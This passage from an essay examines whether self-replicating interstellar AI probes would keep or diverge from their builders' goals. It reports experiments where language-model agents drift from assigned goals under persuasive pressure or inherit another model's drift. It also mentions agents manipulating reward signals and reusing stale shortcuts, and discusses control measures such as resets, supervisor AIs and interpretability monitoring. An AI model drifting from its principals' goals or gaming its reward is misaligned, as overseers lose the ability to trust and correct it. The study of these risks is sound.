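Even a mutation that escaped every check would rarely create a coherent new goal. Most random changes to a complex program make it work worse or not at all. Sagan and Newman's cancer requires a mutation that changes only the probe's goal and leaves it fully competent. The example of the reversed sign shows that such mutations are possible, but they would be a small minority of errors. How far probes with these mutations would spread depends on how they compete with unmutated ones.

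### Wear in the machinery

A probe has to copy its machinery as well as its data, and Kowald argues that the machinery would fail. His model comes from biology. Cells make proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, which are themselves partly made of protein. A faulty ribosome may therefore make defective parts for new ribosomes, leaving them faultier than the original.

Biologists who modelled this process in the 1970s found two possible outcomes. If ribosomes are less accurate than a critical threshold, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. If they are more accurate, the error rate stabilises. Living cells normally stay above the threshold.

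Kowald points out that a probe's cutting, welding and weighing machines would also build their own successors with limited accuracy. He describes the probe's condition after *n* generations by

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ,

where *q* is less than 1. The time the probe needs to copy itself is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d),

where *k* sets the overall speed and *S*_d is the condition below which a probe can't reproduce at all. As *S* approaches *S*_d, the copying time grows without limit.

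Kowald assumes in his main example that each generation loses 5% of its function, so *q* is 0.95, and that reproduction stops when function has fallen to 10%. The first copy takes 500 years, the stars are five light years apart, and each flight takes another 500 years at 0.01*c*. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100. By generation 44 a single copy takes about 91,000 years. At generation 45 function falls below 10%, so the lineage never gets further than 225 light years from home.

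Collapse is certain in this model because *q* is always less than 1 and nothing restores lost function. The distance the lineage covers before it collapses depends heavily on *q*. If each generation lost 0.1% of its function instead of 5%, the lineage would last about 2,300 generations and cover 11,500 light years. If each lost 0.01%, it would last about 23,000 generations and cover 115,000 light years, more than the width of the Galaxy's disc.

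Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, as cells do, but argues that nobody would want to. He estimates that even without ageing, accidents and disease would limit the builders' average lifespan to about 1,000 years, while a probe travelling at 0.01*c* would need 40,000 years to work its way to a star 200 light years away. Builders would therefore care mostly about nearby stars and quick results. High accuracy slows reproduction because it means more inspections, more rejected parts and more equipment, so sensible builders would settle for less accuracy than an endless lineage needs.

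This may describe builders who want to explore their neighbourhood, but builders who want to settle the Galaxy, or an AI that did not expect to die, would have a reason to spend the extra resources that accurate copying requires. Kowald also assumes that the probes follow their program without questioning it, but an intelligent probe that wanted its lineage to continue could notice the decline and improve its tools.

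### Can machinery be corrected like data?

A probe can't correct a worn part by resetting it to the nearest permitted value, as it can with a bit, because a shaft's thickness can be off by any amount. Nor can it find the right thickness by taking a majority vote among three worn shafts. But it still has the digital plans, which specify the correct thickness and the acceptable error. If it can measure a shaft accurately, it can reject or rework a bad one.

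Whether errors accumulate depends on how much of the parent's error the daughter inherits. If the parent's error is *e*, each round of building adds a new error *a*, and the daughter inherits a fraction *b* of the parent's error, then the daughter's error is *a* + *be*. Over many generations, the error keeps growing if *b* is 1 or more, but settles at *a*/(1 − *b*) if *b* is less than 1. For example, if each round adds an error of 1% and the daughter inherits half of the parent's, a lineage that starts with an error below 2% never rises above 2%.

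To keep *b* small, a probe has to measure its work against a standard that does not wear out along with its tools. One such standard is the light emitted by a given kind of atom, which has the same wavelength at every star, so a probe could use it to recalibrate its measurements of length. Engineers have also repeatedly used crude machine tools to make more precise ones, which would be impossible if a machine always passed on all its errors.

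The practical difficulty is that a probe would need to make its measuring instruments, and every material in them, from whatever it found at each star. *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that replication could fail because a probe may be unable to complete the chain of industrial processes without supplies from Earth, or because materials age over journeys of 10,000 years or more. Error-correcting codes would not solve either problem. The metallurgist also asks whether anyone has worked out a complete process for even a simple case, such as turning the iron in a meteorite into finished machine parts.

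If Kowald and the metallurgist are right, there would be fewer colonies, but their values would not be more varied. Kowald stresses that his probes deteriorate without "a single bit" changing in their computers. Every colony within 225 light years would still have the goal the builders gave the first probes, and there would be no colonies beyond that distance.

Wear could affect goals indirectly if worn machines produced worse memory. Suppose the chance of a flipped bit rose a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 per generation. With five copies, the expected number of wrong bits after 10,000 generations would then be about 100 instead of 0.0001. But a lineage this worn would probably last only a few more generations. Over ten generations, the expected number would be only 0.1.

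### Ellery's safeguards

The engineer Alex Ellery has set out the most detailed proposals for keeping self-replicating machines from changing. With Eiben, he recommended that a machine on the Moon carry five copies of its instructions, an idea taken from the Space Shuttle's five computers, and protect them with nested error-correcting codes. Its neural networks would be unable to learn after manufacture. It would also depend on salt from Earth and metals from a central depot, so that people could stop its reproduction by cutting off the supply. Ellery later acknowledged that people could not use such supply controls on a machine at another star.

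Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, relies mainly on error coding and on storing the control system in a read-only form. He presents error coding as an answer to Kowald because it can make copying as accurate as the builders like. Error coding can keep errors from building up in the instructions, but Kowald's probes wear out even when their instructions are intact. A read-only control system would limit learning, yet Ellery writes in the same paper that a probe must adapt to different star systems and that adapting implies learning or evolution. A probe could keep its goal file read-only and still learn new skills, but only if its goals were separate from the rest of its mind.

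Ellery also thinks that the instructions would need to survive only 24 generations, which is enough to produce 424 billion probes if each made two offspring per generation. But this estimate ignores how far the probes would have to travel. At ten light years per hop, the twenty-fourth generation would be no more than 240 light years from home. To cross the disc in 24 generations, the probes would need hops averaging more than 4,000 light years. The longer estimate of 10,000 generations is therefore a safer test of copying, and five copies pass it easily in the example above.

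As another safeguard, Ellery proposes limiting the number of generations, using a design modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. The probe's memory would end in a row of blank cells. Before reproducing, the parent would physically remove one cell from its own row. It would then check a second counter that limits how many offspring it may have, build a blank memory with the same shortened row for its daughter, and copy the data across. When no blank cells remained, the line would end. Ellery warns that a fault in the second counter could allow unlimited reproduction, much as cancer cells escape their limit by rebuilding their telomeres.

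A generation limit would contain a mutant only if the counter still worked, and it would also stop healthy lines. With a limit of 24 generations and hops of ten light years, the probes would halt at about the distance where Kowald's break down. Builders who wanted to settle the whole Galaxy would need a limit so high that it gave little protection, so they would depend mainly on error coding. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, suggests extra layers of coding for the most critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. The goal file would be another obvious candidate for extra coding.

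Ellery and Eiben concede that error coding may only slow evolution, since some error will eventually get through if the population keeps growing. But the delay could easily exceed the time needed to fill the Galaxy, and each further reduction in the error rate takes little extra effort. Builders could probably ensure that their goal survived copying if they guarded against shared faults. Successful copying favours uniformity, since the ten-thousandth probe would carry the same goal file as the first.

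## How an AI's goals can change through learning

Error correction can give a probe a perfect copy of its goal file, but it doesn't stop the probe from learning, and what the probe learns may change its goals. A checksum can't show whether this has happened, because any learning makes the AI differ from the original file, even if its goals stay the same.

### Separate and distributed goals

In the simplest design, an AI stores its goal separately from its knowledge. The planet-mapping AI might have a formula in read-only memory that counts the planets it has mapped. As it learns geology and improves its telescopes, it revises its estimate of which plan will map the most planets, but the formula stays the same.

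Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe human values as a combination of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, spread throughout the mind. A person's honesty, for example, consists of many habits and memories, and a job that rewards small lies can gradually weaken it even if the person never decides to become dishonest. If an AI holds its values in the same way, anything it learns could shift them.

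Present language models seem closer to the human pattern. They learn by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and no known part of a model holds only its goals. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of models' behaviour, including safety and factual accuracy, as they trained for new tasks. Training on example answers changed these aspects the most. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed them too, but much less. Keeping a model close to its original version during training prevented only part of the change.

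Builders could restrict changes to the AI's weights more tightly, but the AI would then learn less. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) studied networks that learn one task after another. Strongly restricting changes to the weights nearly froze the networks' internal representations and limited their ability to learn later tasks.

An AI with frozen weights can still change through its memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents can distort their notes by repeatedly summarising them, for instance by misstating how strongly someone prefers something. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that agents can save shortcuts from past successes and reuse them where they no longer serve the real objective. A probe that did well at three stars by launching its daughter probes early might do the same at a fourth, even if its goal called for waiting there.

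### When a goal's concepts break down

Learning can also disrupt a goal that is stored separately, because the goal refers to things in the world and the AI's understanding of those things can change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that models the world using classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not include atoms at all, and the goal would no longer determine what it should do. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model.

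He worked through a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still go to the right-hand end, but its utility function *U* gives values only to the four cells in its old model.

De Blanc's solution is to find a translation, φ, from the new model to the old one. The agent values a new cell *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)), the value of the matching old cell, or an average if several match. To find φ, a computer program searches for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for where a step will lead and for what the agent will see. In the best result, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the new middle cell matched the two old middle cells with a probability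 of about one half each. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other cell had a value of 0, so the goal survived.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. His program started from random guesses and reached several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. Two identical probes that searched from different starting points could therefore settle on different translations of the same goal.

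Some concepts should survive a change of theory better than others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts, and gives conditions under which one agent's concept is sure to have a counterpart in the other's model. Roughly, the concept has to account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and each part alone has to be enough to infer it. The temperature of a well-mixed room is a good example, since a thermometer in any corner will show it. Many moral concepts may not meet these conditions.

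### Two probes that protect persons

Suppose two probes carry the same instruction to protect persons and have learned what a person is from the same human examples. The adults in these examples can both reason and suffer, so neither probe has had to decide which ability makes someone a person.

At its star, probe A finds a collective of thousands of simple machines. None of them can think alone, but together they reason and keep agreements. They show no sign of feeling anything. Probe A decides the collective is a person because it can reason, and it adopts reasoning as its test for personhood. In an ice-covered ocean, probe B finds animals that plainly suffer but cannot reason. It decides they are persons because they suffer, and it adopts suffering as its test.

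| Kind of mind | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | protects | protects |
| Minds that reason but do not suffer | protects | does not protect |
| Minds that suffer but do not reason | does not protect | protects |

Both probes would pass any test that used only human adults, and both still have the original goal file. But probe A might mine an ocean full of suffering animals, and probe B might dismantle the collective for its metal.

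Whether this is goal drift depends on the original goal structure. If it required the AI to extend the concept of a person by its own best judgment, neither probe has drifted, but if it limited the concept to beings that resemble humans, both have. Researchers have trouble judging this even for agents whose users are nearby. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is still no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

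The two probes now disagree about who counts morally, which is the kind of difference a pluralist hedge needs. If suffering is what matters, probe B has avoided probe A's mistake. But this protection depends on what each probe happened to meet. If both had met the collective first, both might have made the same mistake.

Experience can change the moral judgments of present AI models in a similar way. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests, had them debate each question with another model, and then asked again. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Reading political texts changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of the answers to political questions, depending on the model. When GPT-5 did its own research instead,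 it changed only 1.7% of its answers. No weights changed in any of these tests, so two copies of one model could come to disagree just by having different conversations.

### Goals that refer to the agent itself

Copies can want different things before they have learned anything, if their goal refers to whoever holds it. Suppose a seed's goal is "keep me running". Each copy then wants to keep its own machine running, so if a power plant can support only one of two copies, each wants it for itself. If the goal were "keep at least one of us running", they would have no reason to compete for the plant.

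Philosophers call a goal like "keep me running" agent-relative. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the possibility that such goals could cause conflict between AIs made by emulating the same human brain. People care about themselves in particular, so each copy might pursue its own happiness.

A designer might give an AI an agent-relative goal to avoid ontological crises. De Blanc notes that a goal defined entirely by an agent's own inputs, such as the signal in its reward channel, keeps its meaning whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. He finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Copying adds another difficulty, since each copy would want a high signal in its own channel.

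The argument that a parent would want to copy its goals exactly is also weaker if those goals are agent-relative. A parent that wants to keep itself running gains little from a daughter that wants to keep itself running, and the daughter may become a rival. It would do better to build a daughter with the goal of keeping the parent running.

Such conflicts add danger, but they don't protect against the risk that the colonies' shared goal is worthless. Even if the colonies disagree about who should control a power plant, they are all worthless if a future in which machines merely keep themselves running is worthless.

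### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have measured goal drift in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks step by step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then showed it news and emails that argued for the other goal without ordering a change. A drift score of 0 meant the agent invested as faithfully as it did without pressure, and 1 was the maximum drift. Over 20 runs per setting, average scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the models firmly to ignore everything except their goal reduced the drift in every case.

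In a harder test, the agents had to temporarily pursue the opposite goal as a means to their real one, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell wrong shares it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its real goal after pursuing the opposite one for only 16 steps.

The agents seem to have drifted mainly because they imitated their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

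Newer models resist the same pressure almost completely, but they can continue drift that another model started. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test, with ten runs per setting, and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further in the same direction, and across all the fund experiments only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where the agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room.

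A probe that passes its current memories to its daughter would make a similar handover. The daughter might have resisted the pressures that changed its parent, but it might still accept the result as normal. A daughter that started from an unaltered master file would have no such history to imitate.

An AI's goals can also drift more easily in one direction than another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models instructions that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Each model then worked through 12 programming tasks, in code with comments that argued for the other value. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to favour efficiency, but by the ninth task it violated that instruction in all ten runs. It drifted far less when its instructions favoured security. Saebo and colleagues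 conclude that agents tend to drift towards values they already hold strongly, though Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Such drift could make colonies more alike, because copies of one AI would have the same strongly held values.

Agents now stay on task for hours when nobody is trying to sway them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), four agents built computer games from scratch, typically making around a thousand calls to a model and compressing their working memory several times. AI reviewers checked about 8% of each agent's operations, and between 96% and 100% of those they could judge served the assigned goal. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan less often near the end, in 91.4% of the judged operations, but all of those operations still served the goal. Most of the few real violations broke rules about how to work, such as writing code when told only to plan.

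These experiments are weak evidence about a probe designed to keep its goal for thousands of years. The agents received their goals as written instructions, and goals built in by training may be more stable, as the results of Saebo and colleagues suggest. The agents also worked for hours at most, which is too short to rule out rare failures. If the reviewers had sampled the maximum of 32 operations from each of the benchmark's 108 games and found no deviation, the true rate could still be almost one deviation per thousand operations. An AI that makes one decision a minute makes over 50 million in a century. These figures don't predict how often a probe's goals would change, because a single deviation need not change them for good.

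### How to hold an AI to its goal

None of these agents had the safeguards that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes for an institution that runs many AI systems and wants to keep its values. A colony with enough computers could use these safeguards.

The simplest way to limit these changes is to reset each AI often to a state that the colony has tested thoroughly. This gives the AI's goals less time to change, but it also erases what the AI has learned. Daily resets could work for an AI that inspects welds, but not for one that spends decades designing a factory. Resets would also raise severe ethical problems if the AI were a being that can be wronged.

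To reset an AI fully, a colony may have to reset its memories along with its instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced a model's cautious description of its own character with a decisive one, let it build up memories, and then restored the cautious description. A second model scored how decisive its answers were. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 after the change, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment was small, with only five test tasks.

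For a new or important question, the colony could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask it to decide. The colony could also give several fresh copies the facts in different orders and compare their answers. If the answer depended on the order, something other than the original goal would be affecting it.

This method would remove much of the difference between the two probes that protect persons. If each colony asked a fresh copy of the original about every new kind of mind, without mentioning earlier rulings, both would tend to get the same answer to the same question, whatever they had met before. The colonies would stay faithful to the seed, and the value monoculture would remain.

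The method takes time, and after a million years a fresh copy might need to learn so much about the changed world that its own goals could drift while it caught up. The method could also hold back moral progress, because a fresh copy has heard none of the arguments found since launch and would judge them by its original standards. This would be a little like asking a panel from the year 1700 to approve every reform of the law on slavery.

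A colony could also have AIs that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. The supervisors would not need to understand every detail of a researcher's work, but they would have to approve each new insight or design. This would use computing power and slow research down, because a good idea could not be used until the supervisors accepted it. It might also suppress moral criticism, since *AGI and Lock-in* lists thoughts that show doubt about the founding principles as a possible warning sign.

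Supervisors would have trouble spotting gradual changes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end of a task may find it only after much wasted work. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest tools that read an AI's internal computations, so a supervisor could notice a change of goals without hearing the argument that caused it. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could build AI transparent enough for this.

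Random drift is easier to deal with, because a colony can put a decision to several AIs with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each of five AIs had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three had drifted would be only 0.9%. However, the colony would have to do the same work five times. Voting also wouldn't protect it against an argument that persuaded all five AIs, and the majority would overrule a single AI that had made a moral discovery.

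The most drastic safeguard is to avoid the questions that cause change. If a dilemma keeps leading AIs away from the original values, the colony could choose a safe but second-best option, and train simple AIs to recognise and block the troublesome argument. It could even stop all work in philosophy, or all technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that this could keep a set of values stable even if careful thought would have shown them to be incoherent. The colony would therefore be giving up moral progress to keep its values stable. A probe also couldn't stop learning before it had built its colony, because it wouldn't know what it would find at its star.

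Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they admit they have no argument that rules out every source. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, where a civilisation could stagnate. Leaving aside meetings with aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and give this a probability of at least 20%. These estimates concern what is feasible if somebody wants it, and are little guide to how many builders would want it.

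Builders who doubt their own values have a reason to leave out some of these safeguards, so that their colonies can correct mistakes in those values. This would not necessarily make the colonies' values more varied. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think all institutions that keep studying philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, for example because there are moral facts to discover. If there are no such facts, or the colonies fail to find them, their values will depend partly on what each colony happens to encounter.

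## What happens to copies that cannot communicate

Colonies that learned different things could still settle their differences by exchanging messages if the messages arrived soon enough, but over interstellar distances most would arrive too late.

### How long a message takes

The delays below for Mars, whose distance from Earth varies, come from figures in The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*. Those for Proxima Centauri and the Milky Way come from NASA figures, and those for Andromeda, the nearest big galaxy to ours, come from Scientific American figures.

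| Route | One message | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | over 100,000 years | over 200,000 years |
| Earth to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

Suppose a probe 50,000 light years away finds the suffering animals in their ice-covered ocean and asks Earth whether they are persons. The answer arrives 100,000 years later. The probe could leave the ocean alone until then if it had metal from elsewhere, but some decisions could not wait, such as whether to deflect an asteroid that will hit the ocean in fifty years. Earth would also be judging from a description 50,000 years old. The Space Review similarly argues that legal authority in space weakens with distance once the facts can change before instructions arrive.

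*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) applies this reasoning to whole species. European powers sometimes needed costly military force to control distant colonies, and an "interstellar Napoleon" could not control colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. A species living at many stars would therefore become a "supercivilization", a set of separate cultures that resemble one another only because they have a common origin. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016) concludes that civilisations that evolved separately would also need, at the very least, contact to develop and police shared norms.

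AIs need not die, so a human lifetime is a poor measure of how long they could wait for a reply. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012) suggests that cultures lasting hundreds of thousands or millions of years might form an interstellar community even if nothing travels faster than light, and that a common origin would make this easier. But if a colony's AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, the 8.5 years before a reply from the nearest star would seem to them like 8,500 years.

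Between distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe eventually ends communication altogether. Light that leaves the Milky Way today can reach only places that are now within about 16.6 billion light years. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats this distance as a budget. A probe travelling at a fraction *v* of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v*, because light could have covered that distance in the same time. Each message between the new colony and home uses up another *R*. The greatest distance that allows *n* messages, one after another, is therefore the *R* for which

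*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light years.

The share of colonies within that distance is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. If the probes travel at almost the speed of light, only one colony in eight can ever send a message home, and only one in 27 can ask a question and receive an answer. At a tenth of the speed of light, the shares rise to 75% and 58%, but the probes reach only about a thousandth as many galaxies. Gravity keeps Andromeda and the Milky Way together, so colonies there would face long delays but would not permanently lose contact.

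Olson discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligence cares only about its home planet but gathers resources from elsewhere to protect it. This AI would have no reason to settle places too far away to send anything home, so it would stop expanding before it reached them. The most isolated colonies would more likely come from an AI that valued what happened in each new galaxy for its own sake.

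### One interpreter or many

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare two ways for an institution that runs many AIs to apply a complicated goal. The institution can give its supervisors a full understanding of the goal and have them check that no AI's version drifts too far, or it can appoint a central interpreter to rule on what the goal requires, so that the other AIs only have to want what the interpreter wants.

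They expect such an institution to prefer a central interpreter as far as communication delays allow. The interpreter could put great effort into each ruling. Supervisors could check AIs more easily by comparing an AI's predictions with the interpreter's actual rulings and separately checking whether the AI wanted to follow them. An AI that met an unfamiliar case would ask for guidance, whereas one relying on its own understanding might go ahead and get it wrong. Where the goal gave no clear answer, everyone could follow the same judgment call. If different parts of the institution kept their own versions of the goal, those versions could slowly diverge and lead to conflict.

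The main drawback is that a faulty interpreter would mislead everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using several interpreters and having them settle their disagreements before anyone else relies on their ruling.

Most of these advantages disappear if an answer takes 100,000 years to arrive. A seed sent across the Galaxy would need to carry its own interpreter, which could rule within hours. A fault in one colony's interpreter would do no harm elsewhere, but interpreters in two colonies could give opposite rulings on the same question, and the colonies might not find out for millennia.

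One possible compromise is for colonies to share an interpreter within 50 light years. They would wait at most a century for an answer, but the Galaxy would then contain millions of such groups, and each could differ from the rest. Another is for a colony to act on a local ruling at once and send it to Earth for review. But if the colony had already mined an ocean, a reversal 100,000 years later would not bring back the animals that lived there.

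Finnveden and his co-authors still think that colonies could keep the original goal without contact, provided each expedition's values were stable. Colonies that met again after a long separation might have developed different ways of pursuing it, and an algorithm stored in every seed before launch could settle such differences. This would work only if both colonies still accepted the algorithm's authority and understood it the same way.

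### Two models of drift

Two simple models show how much local correction matters. Both represent a colony's goals as a position on a single scale, where zero is the original goal. The numbers are invented for illustration.

In the first model, goals drift without constraint. Each lineage moves in small random steps, and the variance of its position, a measure of spread, grows by σ² per unit of time. The variances of two independent lineages add, so after a time *t* the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²*t*, which grows without limit.

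In the second model, each colony keeps a copy of the original goal and corrects itself towards it at a rate of θ times how far it has strayed. The variance of the difference between two lineages grows at first, then levels off at σ²/θ, where correction balances new drift.

Let σ² be 1 per million years and θ be 0.5 per million years. At that θ, correction alone would halve a deviation about every 1.4 million years.

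| Time since separation | Variance if goals wander freely | Variance with local correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 million years | 20 | 2 |
| 100 million years | 200 | 2 |

After 100 million years, the typical gap between two lineages (the square root of the variance) is about 14 if they wander freely and 1.4 if they correct themselves. The colonies exchange no messages in either model, so they cannot correct one another, but each can still correct itself against its own stored copy.

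The correction has to be reasonably strong. If θ were 0.01 per million years instead of 0.5, the variance after 100 million years would be about 86.

Messages could also keep colonies' goals similar if drift were this slow. If colonies had no stored original and adopted whatever goals Earth had most recently broadcast, they would differ from Earth only by how much Earth's goals had changed while the broadcast was traveling. The variance of that difference would be 0.1 for a colony 100,000 light years away and 2.5 for one in Andromeda. Broadcasts would therefore keep the Milky Way more uniform than the stored copies do in the example, but they would do slightly worse for Andromeda. Every colony's goals would also follow Earth's as they drifted, whereas stored copies keep colonies close to the original goals.

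Real goals are more complicated than a position on a scale, and they might change in sudden jumps. A colony might also misread its stored original, and correction would then move it towards the wrong values. Copies might not drift independently, since they might share a tendency to favour certain values, as Saebo and colleagues found in coding agents. If the random steps of two lineages drifting without correction had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between them after 100 million years would be 100 instead of 200. Comparing the colonies with each other would then understate how far they had drifted from the original.

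### Coordination without messages

Because copies reason alike, each can predict another without a message by working out what it would do itself.

Two colonies with the same goal may both consider settling a star halfway between them. If both send a probe, one journey is wasted. Each colony can assume that the other is studying the same problem with the same map of the Galaxy. But if they reason in exactly the same way and treat their positions as interchangeable, either both will send a probe or neither will. They need a rule based on a difference that both can see, such as which colony is nearer the centre of the Galaxy. Because they are copies, they have a good chance of thinking of the same rule.

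Colonies can rely less on predicting each other if their interests conflict, as they might if each cared mainly about keeping itself running. Suppose two colonies can each share the stars or try to grab them all. Each gains 3 if both share and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever one colony does, the other gains more by grabbing. But exact copies in matching situations will choose alike, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each.

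Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a copy a reason to share, because its choice doesn't cause the other's choice. Suppose this is a reason to share, and let *q* be the chance that both choose alike. The expected gain is 3*q* from sharing and 5 − 4*q* from grabbing. Sharing is therefore better only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Different evidence can push *q* below that level. For example, one colony may have detected a hostile probe that the other knows nothing about. The first colony could carry a copy of the other's original mind and ask the copy what it would do, but wouldn't know which facts to give it. The first colony would also have to guess what the other colony believed about its own situation. These guesses would get worse the longer the two had been learning separately.

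The colonies could agree before launch to base joint decisions only on facts that all of them were certain to have, such as the date and the positions of the stars. They would then have to ignore their own discoveries when making those decisions, even a discovery that the agreed plan was dangerous. They would also have to keep the reasoning behind joint decisions unchanged, since the others could not predict a colony that revised its reasoning. Copies that wanted to stay coordinated would therefore have a motive to prevent some of the divergence that hedging requires.

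### Whether isolated colonies would agree about morality

If there are moral facts, isolated colonies might all discover them, much as mathematicians at different stars would discover the same prime numbers. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely in that case, but that it is far from guaranteed to change how people act. People might accept a moral truth without being moved by it, or avoid learning it because they suspect it would change what they want.

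The opposing view is that isolated colonies would end up with very different values. Forethought compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. On this view, agreement among people today is weak evidence of agreement in the distant future, because humanity has done little moral reflection so far.

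Isolation would also remove some of the causes of today's agreement. People who share their neighbours' moral views find it easier to trade with them and avoid conflict. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most of its members now disapprove of the practice. Nobody could put such pressure on a colony 50,000 light years away. People also agree about health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. A colony with plenty of both would turn to what it valued for its own sake, and colonies are more likely to disagree about that.

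The builders could test the two views on a small scale before launch. They could run many copies of the AI in separate simulations, give each copy different experiences, let them all reflect for a long time and compare their conclusions. Wide disagreement would count strongly against convergence. Agreement would be less informative, because the copies might still diverge given more time.

Copies that keep agreeing with each other might still be wrong. Forethought distinguishes between conclusions that minds would reach from a wide variety of starting points, including those of aliens, and conclusions that only minds with similar starting points would reach. Copies start as close together as possible, so they could all settle on a conclusion that other careful thinkers would reject. Forethought also says some ideas might be so compelling that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them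 and stop questioning them. Distance would keep such an idea from spreading by radio, but if one copy was vulnerable to it, the others probably would be too.

### Whether drift counts as pluralism

If the values of isolated colonies did drift apart, nobody would have chosen the values they ended up with. Pluralism usually means that people hold different values for reasons of their own, but a colony that had drifted might hold its values only because of accidents in its history. Forethought lists ways humanity could miss a very good outcome even if nearly everyone had the same moral view. In one of them, evolutionary forces decide the future without anyone deliberately choosing it.

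A defender of the hedge can reply that it only requires values to differ, whatever produced the differences. A desert plant's seeds germinate in different years without any plan, and the spread still protects the plant. But the spread has to be wide enough to include a year with rain, and values that drift from a common starting point may stay too close to it.

Suppose the original goal is wrong, acceptable values begin at 5 on the scale, and colonies' positions follow a bell curve. In the model with local correction, a colony is typically only 1 away from the original, so about one colony in 3.5 million would have acceptable values at any given time. Among 100 billion colonies, that would still be about 29,000. But if a colony had to reach 5 on two independent scales to be acceptable, the expected number in the whole Galaxy would be less than 0.01.

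Many more colonies would get that far if they wandered freely. After 100 million years, about 31% would be past 5 on one scale, and about 10% would be past 5 on both. If the original goal was right and only positions within 1 of it were acceptable, about 8% of these colonies would be acceptable on a single scale, compared with about 68% of those with local correction.

Random drift is as likely to make a colony's values worse as to make them better. A colony that revised its goals in response to good moral arguments could do better than chance, but the builders would have to design the seed to be open to them.

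## Which probes spread furthest if their goals vary

Even if colonies' goals changed at random, some goals would spread further than others. A colony that launches many probes early leaves more descendants than one that launches a few late. If the descendants inherit its goals, the goals that lead to many early launches will become more common, whether or not anybody would have chosen them.

Farming may have spread this way. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that results from competition and that almost nobody would have chosen.

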